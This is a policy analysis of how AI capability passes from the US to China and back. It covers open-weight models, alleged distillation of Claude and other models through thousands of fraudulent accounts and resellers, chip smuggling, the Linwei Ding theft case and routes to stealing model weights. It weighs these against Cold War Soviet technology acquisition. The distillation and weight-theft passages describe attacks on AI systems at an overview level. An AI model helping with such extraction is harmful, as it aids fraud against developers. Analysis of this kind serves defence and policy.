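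The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the owner's website or software interface. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on a combined index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model had since reached 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

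The gap grows each day until a better open model replaces the current one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap had since grown by 29 days. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

Other measures give different answers:

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Combined index, 3 December 2026 | about 3 months |
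| Epoch AI | Combined index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking and other cybersecurity skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private tests | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI, a research institute, based its average on its own index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a separate index for cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* collected results from 17 tests and found the largest gap on tests with private questions. Developers can train their models, deliberately or by accident, on questions that are on the internet, so the private tests may give the better estimate. Leading companies also have unreleased models, so all of these figures underestimate the gap between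 the laboratories themselves.

Downloading a model does not show anyone how to make the next one. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. Patel and Han's results suggest that such an account is valuable to withhold, since better data brought larger gains than better recipes. Mozilla favours open AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate what the releases leave out.

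Much of the AI capability that passes through open weights now goes from China to the United States. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both companies used the models openly, and neither needed help from Alibaba or Moonshot.

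Governments have begun considering limits on these exports. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source releases. China could therefore keep sharing its open models while holding back selected new ones, though much will depend on how officials apply the final rules.

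### Distillation and the disputed numbers

Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without giving anyone its weights. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are more useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Companies use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. DeepSeek's R1 paper reports that training six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples made them much better at reasoning.

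American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling their models without permission. In February, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Just Security also reports that Google had documented similar attempts against Gemini. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba-linked operators of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

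Anthropic published larger figures in September, and EconoTimes collected them. The figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives each total as a daily average.

| Laboratory | Exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
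| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* adds that the Alibaba traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts.

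These quantities are large enough to matter. In two weeks in July, DeepSeek allegedly generated about 15 times as many exchanges as there were examples in its own published experiment, which used 800,000. But the totals do not show how many answers were used in training or how much they improved the final models.

Some of the traffic may have been unauthorised resale. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot secretly forwarded its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over ten days. This would be distillation only if Moonshot kept the answers for training.

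The American government's case is broader and has some visible problems. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models and called distillation the "critical core" of the firms' model development. The agencies allege that the firms reached the models through resellers, shared subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". They consider it likely that the Chinese government knew.

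The advisory lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the models on the list came out later, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, so they cannot have contributed to those first versions. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant the updates. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the advisory gives.

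The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released for anyone to use and adapt. The advisory also mentions that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its intended purpose of writing software. These entries don't disprove the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies combined several kinds of activity under one name.

The accused firms have said less than the Chinese government. DeepSeek's researchers told referees at the journal *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that the underlying model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web. Alibaba did not respond when the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, asked for comment in June (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against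 Chinese firm lack substance*). The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later named SenseTime among the laboratories it accused.

China's commerce ministry rejected the American advisory as groundless. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. This response defends the technique but does not address the alleged fake accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fortune*, described the wider dispute as being over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

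Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and wants governments to help stop them, while the Chinese ministry wants to protect national champions from sanctions. Outsiders cannot check how Anthropic attributed the accounts. The real total could be higher, because Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected.

New safeguards may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results, they cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If Chinese models depend heavily on this data, and other American companies adopt equally effective measures, the open-weight gap should widen during 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong showing in November is little evidence either way, because Moonshot had probably gathered most of its training data before the safeguards took effect.

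The American agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful to them. This resembles Weiss's proposal to feed doctored designs to Line X.

### Researchers who change employer or country

Experienced researchers know which experiments failed, how to keep thousands of chips working together and what to try when training goes wrong. Papers often leave out this know-how, and researchers can legally take much of it to a new job, as long as they don't take confidential files or trade secrets.

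Several senior researchers have moved from American companies to Chinese ones. Wu Yonghui left Google after many years to lead research at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, in early 2025. In December 2025 Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. It is not publicly known what the two men were able to contribute from their earlier work.

The larger flow of researchers has been towards the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment reported in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one.

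DeepSeek also shows how much Chinese laboratories can do with people trained in China. In a Hoover Institution study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced where about 200 researchers credited on the company's papers had studied and worked. More than half had never left China to do either, while roughly a quarter had spent time at an American institution. The study could not measure what that quarter had learned in America, or whether they passed it on to the others.

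China appears to worry about losing knowledge too. The Information, an American technology publication, reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand in their passports.

Methods can spread just as quickly between rival companies in the same country. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before accepting a job at OpenAI. Such lawsuits concern files because it is much easier to prove that an engineer copied a file than that the engineer remembered something.

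### Chips that buyers purchase, rent or smuggle

Chips give a developer computing power but no knowledge of how to use it. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones. American rules have allowed it to sell China some less powerful chips, but the limits have changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier rules, then allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.

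A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in another country. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres. American export rules mainly governed where a chip went and largely did not restrict remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend controls to such rentals.

Smuggling has produced the clearest court records. Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the Justice Department, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, falsifying paperwork about the goods and their destination. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those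 of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending about 400 older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

The Hsu case involved enough hardware to train a serious model. If each chip cost $30,000 and performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the $160 million would have bought about 5,300 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under two months. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed this level of compute as the threshold for regulating large developers. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips about a year and a half. Better methods therefore make each smuggled chip more valuable by reducing the operations needed, although a laboratory also needs many chips for experiments that never become products.

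Nobody knows what share of smuggled chips the authorities detect. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is about 26 times the number of chips in the Hsu example. Because the range is so wide, an increase in prosecutions could reflect more smuggling, better policing or both.

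### The Linwei Ding case

The most important proven theft of American AI technology involved the systems that run AI chips. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022.

According to the indictment, the files described Google's own AI chips, its systems for using Nvidia-style graphics chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. They covered how to build and run a data centre for training large models, but did not include the weights of a leading model. Ding copied text from Google's files into a note-taking app on a company laptop and turned the notes into PDF documents, which helped him avoid detection.

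During the same period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another, which planned to build AI computing systems. Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the defendant intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. The defence argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of Google employees could open them, but a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026.

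The verdict establishes that Ding stole the files and for whose benefit. Prosecutors did not have to prove that a Chinese laboratory ever used them, so the case is much stronger evidence of theft than of a gain in Chinese capability.

Google also discovered the theft partly by luck. It found the main uploads only after Ding resigned in December 2023, when it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. A thief who avoided publicity might have escaped notice. Known cases therefore over-represent people who made mistakes and are a poor guide to how often employees steal.

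### Intruders and stolen weights

Hackers also steal AI technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, probably working for the Russian state, that stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system from its maker. The group used AI for much of its work and spent several days working out how the product was built. Anthropic could see this only because the hackers were using Claude.

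China makes similar accusations against the United States. In December 2024, its national cybersecurity response centre said an American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from a materials research institute and a technology company. The centre did not say the secrets concerned AI models, and it published too little evidence for outsiders to check the claim.

Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the finished product in one file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND study (Nevo et al., 2024), identifies 38 ways an attacker might do it, from bribing staff to breaking into servers. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government or rival company stealing a leading closed model's weights.

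Model weights have also leaked after companies shared them with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave selected researchers its LLaMA model, and someone posted a copy online within about a week. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. The New York Times reported that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion but did not announce it publicly.

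That decision is a reason not to treat the lack of confirmed thefts as strong evidence that none have happened. A company might not notice that someone had copied its weights, since the originals would still be there. If it did notice, it might prefer to keep quiet, and the law does not always require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

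## Does the Soviet record tell us whether publication or espionage matters more for AI?

The Soviet record suggests that a government that cannot guard everything should leave publication alone and concentrate on protecting secrets, controlling equipment and catching disloyal insiders. In 1982 the Corson panel found no documented critical loss directly from open scientific communication, and Soviet files later showed that intelligence services were involved in about 90 per cent of the most significant acquisitions. Restricting science would also have slowed American research, which produced much of the technology worth taking. For AI, the same priorities should apply if capability passes between rivals in much the same way.

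The argument depends on only two claims, that restricting publication would do more harm than good and that the same effort would be more useful elsewhere. Both can be true even if open science did some harm.

### Who applies the Cold War to AI?

Few people make the whole argument explicitly, though Wagner and Simon (2026) come close in *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*. They base their proposal for American research with China on the 1985 Reagan directive, which cited the Corson panel's finding and kept fundamental research unrestricted. They would leave some fields fully open, limit others mainly to registered work with allies, and close the rest to foreigners. In their earlier Quincy Institute paper, *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, they appeal directly to history, arguing that during the early Cold War and the space race the United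 States combined "targeted protection" with open channels where these served the public good.

It is unclear how much of AI Wagner and Simon's proposal would leave open. They define the closed fields largely by existing government lists of critical technologies, and AI is on both the White House and Pentagon lists. People can therefore accept the precedent for most of science and still make an exception for AI.

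The economist Qian (2025) wrote that the first Cold War had provided convincing reasons to invest in basic research, and that walling off the United States would be self-defeating. Her examples, which include the internet, personal computers and magnetic resonance imaging, are good evidence that research spending was worthwhile, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from openness.

Others set similar priorities without relying on the Soviet figures. Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research centre and once sat on OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee that AI companies' highest priority should be protecting the weights of their leading models. Feith's testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, listed hacking, insiders and distillation as the three main threats to AI companies and did not include publication.

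Supporters of restricting publication tend to cite a different precedent, the atomic bomb. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for classifying sensitive AI research, even when private researchers do the work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of the most dangerous methods. It also recommends protecting these methods better against theft, which it describes as a more neglected problem than protecting model weights.

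*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations submit their results for review before publishing them. The review would support an international agreement to prevent AI capabilities from improving, which is quite a different aim from staying ahead of one rival. If a method is dangerous in anyone's hands, it matters little whether China would have learned it from a journal or a spy.

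The atomic precedent does not settle the question either. Feith says America's nuclear monopoly lasted only until Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. But the project published almost nothing, so most of what the Soviet Union learned from inside it was bound to come from spies. The Corson panel thought scientists elsewhere could have learned a good deal simply from the bomb's use.

### How closely do the channels match?

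Most of today's AI channels have a recognisable Soviet counterpart, but the differences affect how much a rival gains.

| AI channel | Nearest Soviet counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Journals and conferences | A rival may be able to use a method within months |
| Open-weight models | No close counterpart | Anyone can download a working product |
| Stolen weights | Stolen weapon designs | The thief needs chips, but no factory |
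| Distillation | Goods bought under false assurances | The buyer gains some abilities, not the whole model |
| Researchers who change jobs | Long exchange visits | The move is usually legal and may be permanent |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Diverted production equipment | Chips provide computing power, not the means to make more chips |

### University science and company secrets

The National Academies panel led by Corson treated universities separately because they combine research with teaching, so restrictions on one would damage the other, and because they had never set up broad controls on access. Companies already controlled access to their own secrets and generally accepted the rules that came with defence contracts.

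Companies now develop most of the leading AI models, and the panel's case for openness is a poor guide to what they should publish. Asking OpenAI to keep a training method secret would not disrupt a degree course, and OpenAI would probably have kept it secret anyway. The panel's case is still relevant to university AI research.

The panel's four conditions for restricting university research are more useful, because they can be applied to AI one by one. AI is developing quickly, with little time between discovery and application. It also has both civilian and military uses, and a training method is a production technique in the panel's sense. It is harder to judge whether a particular method would soon give a rival a significant military advantage. Most published AI research fails the last condition, that a rival could not get the technology from a less guarded source, because Chinese laboratories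 publish so much of their own. The panel's test would leave most AI papers unrestricted, but it might justify withholding an important method known only to one or two American companies.

The shift to companies may also have made espionage easier. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American AI developers are often relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated spying. He added that their business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. Suppliers also have access to developers' secrets. Toner described an April breach at Mercor, which provides training data to leading American developers, in which hackers took four terabytes of data.

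### When a paper contains the recipe

The Corson panel considered publications fairly safe because they rarely include the manufacturing "recipe", much of which is hard to write down. But AI methods often consist of mathematics and software, which researchers can write down exactly.

Toner told the senators that a valuable algorithmic secret may take up only a few sentences, or even one, in an internal document. A rival could learn as much from the same sentence in a published paper. For such methods, the panel's distinction between harmless principles and valuable recipes largely disappears.

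It still holds for the practical know-how that AI papers leave out, much of which moves with people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that open research and job changes together keep breakthroughs from staying in one company or country for long.

Know-how may also be getting easier to steal. Lohn gives the example of the machines that print the most advanced chips, which a thief would struggle to build even with the designs. Keeping one running takes decades of experience. But companies are now recording more of their employees' experience digitally for AI agents to use, and hackers can copy those records. During the Cold War, a visitor usually had to work beside someone to acquire such knowledge. Lohn describes a growing risk and does not document a case of this kind of theft.

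These changes make both publication and espionage more important than they were in 1982, because a paper can disclose more of the method and a spy can steal more of the experience that goes with it.

### Publishing or stealing a finished model

The clearest gap in the Soviet precedent is the lack of a close equivalent to open-weight models. A Soviet engineer could learn from a conference paper how to improve a radar, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the product itself. The nearest Soviet examples are probably the computer programs in some public NASA reports, but these were tools for analysing a design. We can therefore infer very little about the effect of releasing weights from the small share of Soviet gains that came from open science.

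Such releases can have direct military uses. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* reports that the Chinese military already uses American open models. But concern about these releases is not a reason to restrict ordinary papers, because a government could restrict only the releases.

A rival that steals weights gets the same kind of product, but from a more advanced model. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes it difficult but not impossible to copy out of a company. The thief would avoid months of work and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs, and could then modify the model. It could also make as many exact copies as it liked, without having to work out how to manufacture them, as a Soviet ministry did with a stolen chip.

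China would still need chips to run those copies, and chips are its main weakness. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that China has some of the world's best AI engineers but cannot make the most advanced chips on the scale it wants. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei may produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. A chip shortage would limit how widely China could use a stolen model, but it would matter less for a task that needs few copies, such as searching a particular system for security flaws.

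### China is better at using what it gets

The Soviet Union gained less from every channel because it absorbed technology poorly. China is in a much stronger position. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable AI systems, and Toner warned against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American leaders. American estimates put the Soviet Union years behind in microelectronics and other dual-use technology.

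The difference in lag partly reflects how quickly AI models replace one another. American technology may also explain some of it. The Institute for Progress points out that DeepSeek relied heavily on American technology, while the Soviets built Sputnik with their own. But a laboratory that can turn foreign technology into a competitive model within months is good at absorbing it.

Soviet secrecy kept the scientists who read foreign journals apart from weapons designers. At a Chinese AI company, the people who read a paper may also train the next model. This difference probably increases the importance of publications more than that of other channels.

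### Distillation is closer to a broken contract

Distillation is hard to class as either publication or espionage. The distiller buys answers that a model's owner is willing to sell, then breaks the terms of sale by using them to train a competing model. This resembles the Soviet purchase of riveting equipment for supposedly civilian use. When the distiller uses fake accounts and resellers, it is more like Richard Mueller's use of front companies.

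Toner calls such distillation a breach of contract and says it cannot be used to steal a whole model. It can help a developer speed up or skip parts of training. Lohn says it is uncertain whether American laws on computer crime, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibit it.

How analysts label an acquisition could decide which channel appears to matter most. Anthropic attributed millions of exchanges to Chinese laboratories. An analyst who classed them as espionage could conclude that espionage was by far the largest channel for AI, while one who classed them as misuse of a purchase could conclude the same about trade. The VPK's statistics had a similar problem, because they recorded who obtained an item but not how.

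What distillation is called also matters less than how to stop it. Companies have to identify suspicious customers, because checking employees' backgrounds or reviewing research papers would not stop distillation. Toner notes that many of the methods for identifying these customers would also block legitimate ones.

### Past share and the effect of closing a channel

A government deciding which channel to close needs to know how much closing each one would slow its rival. A channel's share of past Soviet acquisitions measures only how much came through it, so the government could not decide from those shares even if the AI channels matched the Soviet ones perfectly.

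The second National Academies panel, which studied export controls in 1987, reported a Soviet estimate that about 70 per cent of the items the Soviets acquired, probably meaning the most important ones, were under Western export controls. The share was much the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when the controls were looser. Tighter controls could still have reduced the amount the Soviets acquired, because the share would also have stayed at 70 per cent if they had gone from acquiring 70 controlled items out of 100 to 35 out of 50.

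A simple formula separates what a government needs to know:

*Gain prevented = N × V × U × D*

Here N is the number of items that closing the channel would stop, and V is the average value of each item if the rival uses it successfully. U is the chance of successful use. D is the chance that the rival could not soon get the same thing, or something equally good, another way.

The first three factors describe what the rival gains through the channel. Past records can help estimate them, but they are little help with D because they don't show what the rival would have obtained anyway.

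Suppose a government can stop either all theft or all publication of one kind of AI research. The numbers below are invented, and value is in arbitrary units.

| | Theft | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Items a year (N) | 20 | 50 |
| Value of each (V) | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of successful use (U) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Rival's gain through the channel | 100 | 40 |
| Share of the total gain | 71% | 29% |
| Chance of not getting it soon otherwise (D) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
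| Gain prevented by closing the channel | 10 | 20 |

Theft accounts for 71 per cent of the rival's gains, yet stopping publication would slow the rival twice as much as stopping theft would. This could happen if the rival's own engineers were about to discover most of the stolen methods, while the papers came from a laboratory well ahead of everyone else. If the two values of D were swapped, the past shares would be the same, but stopping theft would prevent a gain of 50 and stopping publication only 4.

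Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a way to think about D. A rival may obtain a substitute for a withheld model through theft, distillation, another developer's release or its own research. Commey gives each route a yearly rate and adds the rates together. If the total is λ, the chance that the rival still has no substitute after *t* years is:

*D = e^(−λt)*

If D is 0.5 after one year, the average wait for a substitute is about 17 months. If D is 0.1, the average wait is about five months. As a baseline for exploring the model, Commey assumes that a well-resourced adversary waits an average of 1.05 years, which gives a D of 0.39 after one year. The 1.05-year figure is not an estimate for China.

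Adding the rates also assumes that each route works independently. A rival that lost one route would probably try harder on the others, as the VPK could by giving an order to a different collector. The real D would then be lower than the formula gives. The Corson panel likewise warned that even completely effective American controls would close "but one channel among the many".

Other developers can also lower D. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, which defends open models, reports that the Japanese company Sakana AI matched the performance of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models with Fugu, a system that coordinates multiple AI agents on a shared task. Sakana designed Fugu to get round restrictions on access. In cases like this, guarding one model's weights delays a rival only until someone finds another way to get similar results.

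### What would closing a channel cost?

The formula leaves out the harm to the side that closes the channel. The Corson panel put this harm at the centre of its case for "security by accomplishment", a strategy of staying ahead through faster progress instead of secrecy. It argued that open communication helps researchers find errors, avoid wrong paths and build on each other's newest ideas. Its main economic example was the transistor. American researchers shared information about it freely in the early 1950s, and the panel credited that openness with the later American lead in electronics and computing.

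The panel knew that the Soviets would read American research. It accepted the risk because American industry could turn new science into products faster than Soviet industry could. If scientists in both countries read the same paper, the United States would gain more from it and could move further ahead.

This argument is plausible, but the panel did not measure how much harm restrictions would do. The claim that limiting publication would have done more harm than good is therefore a judgement, with much less evidence behind it than the figures on who collected what. The panel also noted an argument that the Soviets might introduce some technologies sooner because they redesigned their weapons more often, but it had not been able to investigate this.

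The Corson panel's main premise is weaker for AI, because China can use a published method almost as quickly as the United States can. But the United States has more to gain from openness than it did in 1982. The panel could point to only a few cases in which Soviet scientists had contributed significantly to American research. Wagner and Simon argue that China now leads in many scientific fields and that cutting ties is making it harder for Americans to see what Chinese scientists are doing. Openness may therefore help Americans more by keeping them informed about Chinese research than by widening any lead they have.

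Critics of openness do not always answer the Corson panel's argument. The panel did not expect widely shared information to stay out of adversaries' reach, but the Federation of American Scientists objects that current policy expects this. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* objects that the Pentagon still allows fundamental research with Chinese organisations that it has listed as security threats. This objection is stronger because joint research can pass on know-how that a paper leaves out, a concern the Corson panel shared.

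The drawbacks of closing each channel can change which one is worth closing. In the invented example, suppose that stopping publication would set back the government's own researchers by 15 units, while stopping theft would have drawbacks of only 2 units. The net benefit would be 5 for stopping publication and 8 for stopping theft, so protecting secrets would be the better choice after all. The advice drawn from the Soviet precedent would be right, but not because of the past shares.

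Protection against espionage also has drawbacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that more than a tenth of researchers at American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many other employees would struggle to get a security clearance. Strict vetting could therefore drive away people the companies need. Lohn says American policies that repelled foreign researchers have already helped China recruit. Toner recommends careful checks on the people who handle the most sensitive secrets and opposes broad measures against immigrants.

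It may also be impossible to stop espionage completely. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it implausible that companies could keep secrets from the most capable states, and recommends security strong enough to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. If that is right, N in the formula is much smaller than the number of items a superpower's spies would try to steal.

Withholding model weights may delay friendly users more than the intended target. In Commey's baseline, a well-resourced adversary has a 39 per cent chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary defenders such as software maintainers. Small-time criminals may have no other route, so withholding a model hinders them most. Commey does not conclude that releasing models is generally better. The choice depends partly on whether a government worries more about a foreign state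 or about criminals.

A complete ban would bar useful technology from coming in as well as going out. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to stop all exports of AI models to China and all imports from it, including open models, according to Just Security. American companies that have built products on the Chinese models Qwen or Kimi would have to replace those models.

Toner argues that companies could disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue and their reasons for considering a model safe without helping competitors much. She would treat training recipes and full datasets differently. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* goes further and proposes that leading companies publish more about the science of AI and how far they have automated their own research. Some of that information could help a rival, and Anthropic has already withheld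 details of this kind for competitive reasons.

China faces the same trade-off. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. If China holds back its best work, Americans will gain less from keeping the exchange open. But the Corson panel defended open publication when the Soviet Union was giving little in return.
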